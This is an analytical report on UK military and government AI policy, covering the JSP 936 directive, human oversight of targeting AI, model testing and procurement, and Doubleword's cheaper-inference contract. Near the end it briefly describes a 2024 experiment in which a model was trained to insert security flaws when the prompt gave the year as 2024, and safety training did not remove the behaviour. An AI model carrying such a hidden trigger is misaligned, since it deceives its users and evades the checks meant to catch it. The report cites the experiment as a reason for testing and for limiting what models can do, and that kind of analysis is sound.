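When the Cabinet Office announced Arondite's contract, it said that "ethically, responsibly and rapidly" introducing AI tools would be critical to the UK's ability to defeat its adversaries. It did not explain what "ethically" and "responsibly" require, but the Ministry of Defence has detailed rules on both. The most important are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive that the ministry's staff must follow whenever they develop, buy or use AI. The ministry's current version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a new version may be due.

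The directive applies to software that suggests courses of action to commanders as well as to AI in weapons. It should therefore cover Sovereign Harness, whatever its two new capabilities turn out to be. It excludes common office tools whose output could do little harm.

The directive uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for good practice. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing the tools that staff would need to comply. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

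### Principles and accountability

The ministry has five ethical principles for AI:

- Human-centricity: project teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: particular people must answer for what the system does and have clear means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who use or oversee the system must understand it well enough for their role.
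- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended bias and harm, and reduce them.
- Reliability: the system must perform acceptably, cope with unexpected inputs and resist attack.

The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning system made a particular decision. It relies instead on testing, which can show how often a system goes wrong even when the reason is unclear.

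Each large organisation within the ministry, such as the Navy or the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper checks. All have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, a yearly statement that its AI meets the principles, with evidence that an auditor could check.

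A project has to identify who is responsible for each part of the work, such as the accuracy of the training data, so that responsibility does not fall only on the soldier using the system. When a system passes from development into use, the senior officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. This requirement could matter for Sovereign Harness if Taskforce RAID oversees its development and the Navy later puts it into service.

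The risk rating determines how senior the approval must be.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves the project |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, which is a weakness when the main safeguard is a person. Suppose a project is rated "moderate" because an officer will check the AI's advice. If officers accept nearly everything the AI suggests, the true risk is higher and the decision may have gone to someone too junior.

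### How much human involvement the rules require

The ministry's standard for AI in weapons is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The directive contains no general rule that a person must approve every attack. For each agreed use, a project must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person can decide. A commander could still exercise control beforehand by limiting where and when the system may fire. The law of armed conflict also applies, and teams must take legal advice from the start.

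Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the ministry's wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Allies use similarly flexible terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Some flexibility is reasonable, because one fixed rule would be hard to write for both missile defence and a planned air strike. But the campaigners are right that the public cannot tell what the ministry's standard means in practice unless the ministry explains how it has applied that standard to particular systems.

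The rules are looser when AI only gives advice. Teams "should" identify other sources of information so that they can judge how strongly the AI influences the operator, and an expert "should" make additional checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. Neither measure is compulsory, although these are the measures most likely to catch a commander's over-reliance on AI.

The ministry leaves users to check AI output themselves in low-risk office work. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a Freedom of Information request had confirmed that individual staff are responsible for verifying AI-generated information. That may be acceptable for meeting minutes, but a policy document can influence much more serious decisions.

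### The dispute over faster decisions

The military case for AI is largely about speed. A missile launcher may move within minutes of firing, so an army that takes an hour to find it, choose a weapon and approve an attack will be too late. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons could greatly improve the armed forces' ability to find and attack targets quickly. In its June 2026 letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence stressed the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries do.

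The Army is already buying software of this kind. It has chosen 26 companies under a £900 million framework to develop AI that supports targeting decisions. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting weakens oversight and will "inevitably mean more civilian casualties".

Critics cite a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target from outdated data and that human oversight failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

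Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days. Working round the clock for five days, one team would have had about seven minutes for each target, and ten teams would have had a little over an hour. Palantir, whose software the US military uses, says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Drone Wars UK replies that people tend to trust computers too much.

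Old data could have misled human planners too, so the strike does not prove that AI was the cause. It does show that human approval is a weak safeguard if people have too many decisions to make. Whether faster analysis protects civilians depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

The limited evidence on actual harm does not support the optimistic view that targeting AI reduces it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, but that alone does not show that the AI was responsible, because other aspects of the campaign may also have changed.

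*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot compare civilian harm from attacks planned with and without AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and dependence on private contractors.

Some supporters of military AI want stronger safeguards too. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical protections. Cole and Wilkinson acknowledge that AI can speed up decisions and free people for harder work, but call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use it.

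In October 2026, Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran cited a UN resolution, work with NATO and discussions about "practical risk-reduction measures". She mentioned no binding international rules.

### The AI Model Arena

The Ministry of Defence has created a quicker way to compare suppliers' AI models. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a secure platform that can assess up to 100 models at once. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed the platform with Advai, a British company that tests AI, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

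The Arena measures performance, reliability, robustness and security. For a model that recognises vehicles, performance might be the share of tanks it finds in clear photographs, and reliability might be whether it keeps doing so across repeated tests. Robustness would be how well it copes with fog or a damaged camera, and security would be how well it resists an enemy who paints a pattern on a tank to fool it.

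Buyers can use the results to see which models deserve a closer look, and suppliers get feedback they can use to improve. A good result can get a company into one of the ministry's innovation programmes, but the model needs fuller testing before the armed forces can deploy it.

In September 2026, for example, Taskforce RAID sponsored a Ministry of Defence competition, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, for software that lets drones in a swarm recognise military objects. In the first stage, which lasted just under four weeks, the ministry judged how the models performed on its data instead of relying on written proposals. Successful companies could then spend about two weeks improving their models with military users and more realistic data. In the third stage, planned for early 2027, companies can develop their models further and show that they are suitable for continued work with the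 ministry.

The Arena is probably less informative about a system such as Sovereign Harness. A model could do well on its own but badly once connected to Cobalt, so the ministry would have to test the two together.

The investment fund that helped develop the Arena also owns part of Agon, a defence AI company, so it would have a financial interest in the results if Agon or another of its companies entered a model. Testing every model on the same data reduces the room for favouritism, provided no supplier sees the data in advance.

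### What CSIS found missing

Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month fast lane for software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, Di Cooke, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that these reforms have made buying faster without dealing with what is different about AI.

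The ministry can't enforce the directive unless its buyers can judge a supplier's evidence. Cooke cites a 2025 inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee, which found that the ministry was short of AI staff and that AI expertise had limited influence on buying decisions.

The ministry's standard contract terms on intellectual property deal with patents, designs and technical documents, but Cooke argues that they do not properly cover training data, model parameters or test data. Without rights to these, the ministry may be unable to retest a model, repair it or move it to another supplier. Contracts also often treat monitoring and retraining after delivery as optional extras, although a model can become less accurate as conditions change.

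The third is a shortage of outside testers who understand defence. The ministry may not have enough staff to check all the AI it plans to buy, and a supplier's tests of its own product are a poor substitute.

Cooke makes six recommendations:

1. Train all procurement staff in the basics of AI, and give specialist training to those who manage riskier projects.
2. Agree a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, so that buyers can compare them.
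3. Make the AI Model Arena permanent, and use its results as a baseline for monitoring models in service.
4. Write contracts that secure data rights, reveal which other companies' models and components a product uses, and make it possible to change supplier. A neutral third party would hold copies of important files in case the supplier failed.
5. Require and pay for testing throughout a system's life, with conditions agreed in advance for when to retrain a model.
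6. Build a market of independent testers by publishing the evidence needed at each risk level and certifying companies to check it.

The brief analyses policies and contract terms, and does not identify a British system that failed because of these gaps. But other research has found similar problems. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) found that American controls on AI often exist in policy but are missing from the guidance that project teams follow, so teams may rely on whatever the contractor proposes. A research paper summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* identified eight areas where the British directive is difficult to apply, including how to manage evidence and how people work with AI.

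The ministry had already begun some of the work Cooke recommends. One of its commercial teams helped develop a training course on how to buy AI, and the Defence AI Centre is drawing up a framework of AI skills. In a handbook published in 2026, the centre also tells developers to manage risks throughout a system's life, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In December 2025 the ministry awarded £17.5 million of technical support work to five companies, including Deloitte and Advai, according to Find a Tender.

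### Testing again after a change of model

Approving one model does not show that its replacement is safe. The new model may be better on average but still fail at something the old one did well. The directive requires testers to check both new and existing behaviour after an update, a practice called regression testing, and gives retraining on new data as an example. Switching to another company's model is a bigger change, so it should need at least as much testing.

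The table shows what this could involve for a military planning tool.

| What to test | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on each task, including rare and difficult cases | Repeat in full |
| Response to misleading or hostile inputs | Repeat in full, because models have different weaknesses |
| Requests for data and actions | Repeat with the software that will carry them out |
| Speed and memory use | Repeat on each type of computer that will run the model |
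| Trials with military users | Repeat at least partly, because users have learned the old model's habits |
| Permission rules and logs | Check briefly if the surrounding software is unchanged |
| Ethical risk and legal advice | Review, and redo if the use or the risk has changed |

The paperwork may take as long as the tests. The directive requires staff to document the origin of all the data used to train and test a model. Developers of leading commercial models rarely disclose all their training data, so this requirement will be difficult to meet, and it will apply again to every new supplier. If the model is foreign, the senior officer's team must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

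A common interface reduces the work of connecting models much more than the work of testing them. Each program uses a model for a different job, so ten programs and five models still make 50 combinations to test. Replacing one model takes one new adapter and ten sets of tests.

Computers can run many of these tests overnight, but people have to judge some of the results. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 representative cases with no serious mistakes. If an experienced planner takes 20 minutes to assess each answer, that is 100 hours of work for one task. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases and 1,000 hours.

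Testing time also limits how up to date the armed forces' AI can be. If developers release a better model every six months and the ministry needs three months to approve each one, the model in service will be between three and nine months old. If approval takes two weeks, it will be between two weeks and six and a half months old.

Cooke recommends a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on recent data for the same job. Changes to a model's design, use or level of risk would still need full testing. Swapping one supplier's model for another's would probably count as a change of design, so the faster route might not help with the kind of switch Arondite has promised.

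The directive does not specify how different a new model has to be before the whole system needs fresh approval, although it lists new processors and operating systems as examples of "substantive" changes to a system that hosts AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) found a similar gap in American policy on autonomous weapons, which requires another review after a "substantial" model update but does not define "substantial".

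The ministry can keep most of the speed in an emergency by testing reserve models in advance, though it would need to retest them whenever the software or the task changed. It would also need to know exactly which version it had approved, since the supplier can change a remotely run model without the customer doing anything. Cooke suggests that contracts set a minimum notice period for such changes.

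### The conditions in Arondite's contract

According to the Cabinet Office's announcement of the contract, the ministry will be able to swap models "in and out". The announcement does not say who will decide that a new model is ready, what tests it must pass or how the ministry has rated the project's risk. Swapping could therefore mean switching between a few models that the ministry has already approved, or putting a newly released model into service within days, which would be much harder to do safely.

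Some secrecy is justified because detailed test results could show an enemy where a system is weak. Publishing the risk rating and the level of approval would reveal much less, and would fit the directive, which calls for "as much transparency as possible within the security constraints" of defence work.

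## Doubleword's £2 million contract for cheaper AI in government

Doubleword's contract has a numerical target of halving the cost of each unit of AI output. That should make it easier to judge than Arondite's, but the Cabinet Office did not say which cost the company has to halve. Depending on which cost it meant, Doubleword may already have met the target or may find it very hard to reach.

### The company and the service

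Meryem Arik, Jamie Dborin and Fergus Finn founded Doubleword in 2021 under the name TitanML. Arik and Dborin had studied physics at Oxford, according to Somerville College's *Somerville alumni lead AI start-up to £9m funding boost*. Dborin and Finn later did research at University College London on compressing models for quantum machine learning, a field that combines AI with quantum computing. Arik (2025) explained in *Doubleword raises $12M Series A led by Dawn Capital* that they realised the same techniques could make ordinary AI cheaper to run. The £2 million contract is worth about a fifth of that $12 million funding round.

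In 2025 Doubleword mainly sold software that helped businesses run models on their own computers. By January 2026 its *Terms of Service* (2026) also covered models that it hosts for customers. His Majesty's Token Service is closer to the hosting business, because officials will use the models for 18 months without having to manage the software.

Some officials already have a similar service. In the UK government's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), the trade department described running models on its own data platform. Several teams share the machines, and staff monitor use and try to fit larger models onto smaller computers. Doubleword will need to be cheaper than both services like this one and commercial AI.

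Wraight, citing Doubleword's post on the project, said the company would first test the service on the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI. These machines are in heavy demand. Start-ups applied for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply only about 48 million in a year, even running nonstop. A permanent service for officials would therefore probably have to move to other computers, and the government has not said which ones.

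It has not named the models either. Doubleword tested China's DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Isambard-AI, so that model or a successor is an obvious candidate. The company also runs Nemotron 3 Super, an American open model from Nvidia. Arik told Wraight that government would get "a real choice of models, including open models hosted in Britain", so the service might offer closed models too.

### Half of what?

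The Cabinet Office said the 50% target "builds on" Doubleword's earlier threefold gain on Isambard-AI. This probably means the company must halve the cost again, to a sixth of the original, but it could also mean that the earlier gain counts towards the target. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The first two rows assume the same machine at the same hourly cost.

| Starting point | What a 50% cut would require |
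|---|---|
| Near-standard settings on one Isambard-AI node: 5,856 tokens per second | 11,712 tokens per second, which Doubleword passed in July |
| Doubleword's tuned result on that node: 17,634 tokens per second | 35,268 tokens per second |
| The best free software available when the project ends | Twice that software's output, whatever it is by then |
| What departments now pay for closed models | Perhaps only a switch to a cheaper open model |

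The second target would be hard to reach on one node. Finn's timings suggest that Doubleword would have to remove almost all of the main remaining inefficiencies. Using newer chips or spreading the work across many nodes could make it easier, but the government would then need to include the cost of any new equipment.

The third is the fairest test of what Doubleword adds, because free software is also improving quickly. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reported a fivefold rise in throughput since the model's release, without slowing each user's answers. If the government compares Doubleword's software in 2028 with free software from 2026, it could credit the company with savings that free software would have delivered anyway.

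The fourth starting point would make the target far too easy. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat ran a large open model for thousands of coding agents at a fifth to a tenth of the cost of commercial services. IBM has an interest in such results, but they suggest that a department could halve its costs by changing models, without any new invention.

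The "unit of output" also needs a definition. If it is a token, a model that uses a lot of tokens can look cheaper than it is. For example, a model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task. A better unit would be a finished piece of work, such as a letter summarised to an acceptable standard.

### When the saving would repay £2 million

The break-even calculation is simple:

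**work needed to break even = cost of the contract ÷ share saved = £2 million ÷ 0.5 = £4 million**

The £2 million contract pays for itself once the government has used the cheaper service for work that would otherwise have cost £4 million. This calculation excludes the supercomputer time. If the project used a million GPU hours worth £2 each (an illustrative price), the public cost would double to £4 million and the break-even point would rise to £8 million.

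How long £4 million of work takes depends heavily on the original price. If 500,000 officials each asked for ten 400-token answers every working day, they would use 440 billion output tokens a year. The table uses two illustrative prices and ignores the cost of input. The lower price is the cost of Doubleword's untuned test on a node costing £8 an hour.

| Original cost per million output tokens | Yearly bill | Yearly saving at 50% | Time to repay £2 million |
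|---|---|---|---|
| £0.38 | £167,000 | £84,000 | 24 years |
| £10 | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | 11 months |

So the contract would save too little if officials would otherwise have used a cheap open model for short answers. It makes more financial sense if it replaces expensive models or if government starts using far more AI. Much heavier use is quite likely, because AI agents read long files and work through many steps, which takes many more tokens than a request for a summary. If agents raised use 25-fold, the savings over even the cheap model in the first row would repay the contract within a year.

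Total spending can also rise as the unit cost falls, if use grows enough. A department that halves the cost of an answer and then asks for three times as many will spend 50% more. Something similar has happened in business, where one large technology company reportedly went $500 million over its AI budget in a single quarter (Liu, 2026, *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have*).

A bigger bill isn't necessarily a failure, since the extra answers may be useful, but the government shouldn't count the full saving on them. If the price of an answer falls from 10p to 5p, a department saves 5p on each one it would have bought anyway. An answer it buys only because of the lower price was worth less than 10p to it, so the benefit is between nothing and 5p.

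### From overnight jobs to live answers

Doubleword's threefold gain came from large batches of non-urgent work. Batch processing suits jobs such as sorting consultation responses, but an official writing to a constituent needs the answer in seconds.

Other companies' results suggest that good engineering can make live services much faster too. Yoneda (2026), in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, tuned a 754-billion-parameter model for quick replies. At first, one request in ten waited at least 59 seconds for its first token. Yoneda cut that figure to 3.8 seconds on the same type of chip, and a machine with newer chips met all the speed targets with 90 users. Doubleword's slow test had 2,752 requests in progress on half as many chips. The two tests used different models and hardware, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show roughly how much capacity an operator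 may give up for speed.

The size of a software gain can also depend on how the operator measures it. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reported three times the peak throughput of vLLM, the free software that Finn also started from. But with more than a hundred sessions running at once, each user's work went only twice as fast.

Office hours also raise costs. A machine used for eight hours each weekday is busy for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If the government pays for it all week, each token costs about four times as much as on a machine in constant use. Doubleword could reduce this cost by using the same machines to answer officials during the day and run other jobs overnight. It could also share them between departments, although most officials work similar hours.

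Agents complicate the calculation because they repeatedly send the same long text to a model, adding a little each time. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, reported that long, multi-step agent work now dominates the traffic on commercial AI services. In their benchmark, the software could reuse saved results for more than 95% of the text. Finn's test used random text, so it shows little about how well Doubleword's software would handle this repetition. Hess noted that agents also produce unpredictable bursts of requests, so an operator needs spare capacity.

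Some of Doubleword's methods suit particular machines. FlashOffload, its technique for processing long prompts, relies on the very fast link between the two halves of a GH200 chip. On a server with a slower link, the GPU would spend more time waiting for data. Doubleword's attention layout should transfer more easily to other machines because it depends on the design of DeepSeek's models. It may bring a smaller gain with models that handle attention differently.

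### A fair comparison of open and closed models

The most useful result of the contract could be the planned comparison of British-hosted open models with closed models overseas on performance, cost, speed and energy use. Departments could use the findings even if they never bought anything from Doubleword.

The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to open models. Officials should therefore choose the tasks and marking rules before they see any results. They should give every model the same tasks and spend equal effort on each one's instructions. Markers should not know which model wrote an answer, because someone who expects the famous closed model to be better may mark it more generously.

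The cost comparison needs the most care because the price of a closed model already includes its supplier's idle machines, staff and profit. For the British service, the government would have to add these and security checks to the cost of the chips. It should also count the cost of the time officials spend correcting mistakes, which can easily exceed the price of the tokens.

Suppose, for example, that an open model costs 2p per summary and one summary in ten needs correcting, while a closed model costs 10p per summary and one in 25 needs correcting. Each correction takes an official ten minutes and costs £5.

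| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the summary | £0.02 | £0.10 |
| Average cost of corrections | £0.50 | £0.20 |
| Total | £0.52 | £0.30 |

The closed model is cheaper overall, although its price is five times as high. Halving the open model's price would save only a penny. If the two models were equally accurate, the open one would cost 22p overall and the closed one 30p. Testers would need to mark about 280 summaries from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference in accuracy in this example.

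The planned comparison also changes both the model and where it runs. If the British service were faster, the cause might be the model, the shorter distance or Doubleword's software. The government could separate these by also testing the same open model on another company's machines. It could also test British alternatives such as Argyll, which hosts open models at a site in Scotland, according to ITPro's *Argyll and SambaNova team up to launch sovereign AI cloud*.

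Energy use will be difficult to compare because suppliers of closed models rarely publish how much each request consumes. Doubleword can measure its own machines, but testers may have to estimate the figures for closed models. Nvidia says Isambard-AI runs entirely on zero-carbon electricity, which reduces its emissions but not its energy use.

Some of the work may be too sensitive to send overseas. If the testers leave it out, they will learn less about the jobs for which British hosting matters most. They could test the services on realistic invented documents, then check only the British service on the real ones.

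### How sovereign is it?

His Majesty's Token Service does well on some tests of sovereignty and badly on others. The supplier is a British company, TYTN Limited, which trades as Doubleword, and the computers will be in the UK. The company's backers include a Japanese fund and foreign technology executives. Isambard-AI is a public machine, but all its chips are Nvidia's. They would keep working if the United States banned new sales, but the UK could not easily replace or add to them. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* is meant to build British strength in chip design and inference hardware, but that will take much longer than 18 months.

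The main advantage is control of the models, because nobody abroad can remotely switch off a copy the government already holds. British users of Fable 5 lacked this protection in June. The Commons science committee cited that episode and the later restrictions on OpenAI's newest models when it warned that Britain might be unable to rely on friendly countries for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

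The government should also be able to replace Doubleword. Finn has published the altered code from the July test, and the rest of the software was free, so another company could run the same model. That company might not be able to run it as cheaply if Doubleword keeps its later improvements private.

A developer cannot withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, but the model will go out of date. DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash by November, four months after Finn published results for a preview of V4. Over 18 months, Doubleword will probably have to replace its models several times and retune its software for some of the new ones. If the developer stopped publishing new models, the government would still have the old ones, while users of closed models would move on to newer ones. The government could train its copy further on British data, but that would cost money and would probably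 not close a large gap.

Hidden flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can read billions of parameters and work out everything a model will do. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to add security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests could therefore miss a similar flaw in a public model, though the experiment does not show that DeepSeek or anyone else has hidden one.

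A model's parameters are only numbers, so they cannot send data abroad by themselves. The risk comes from what the surrounding software does with the model's output. A model that summarises letters on an isolated network can mislead an official, but one that can run programs or send emails could do much more damage. Limiting what a model can do protects the government whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental.

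Models can also come with code, which should be checked like any other software. In the Isambard-AI test, Finn used the "trust-remote-code" setting, which lets vLLM run code supplied with a model. This is common in research, but a government service should review the code first and keep a fixed copy so that nobody can change it later.

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers may train their models accordingly. Any resulting bias is unlikely to affect a model that sorts planning applications, but could affect one that summarises news about Taiwan for a diplomat. Testers could have several models summarise the same articles and look for facts that only one leaves out. An American model such as Nemotron would avoid this concern, but it could have other biases and would need the same test.
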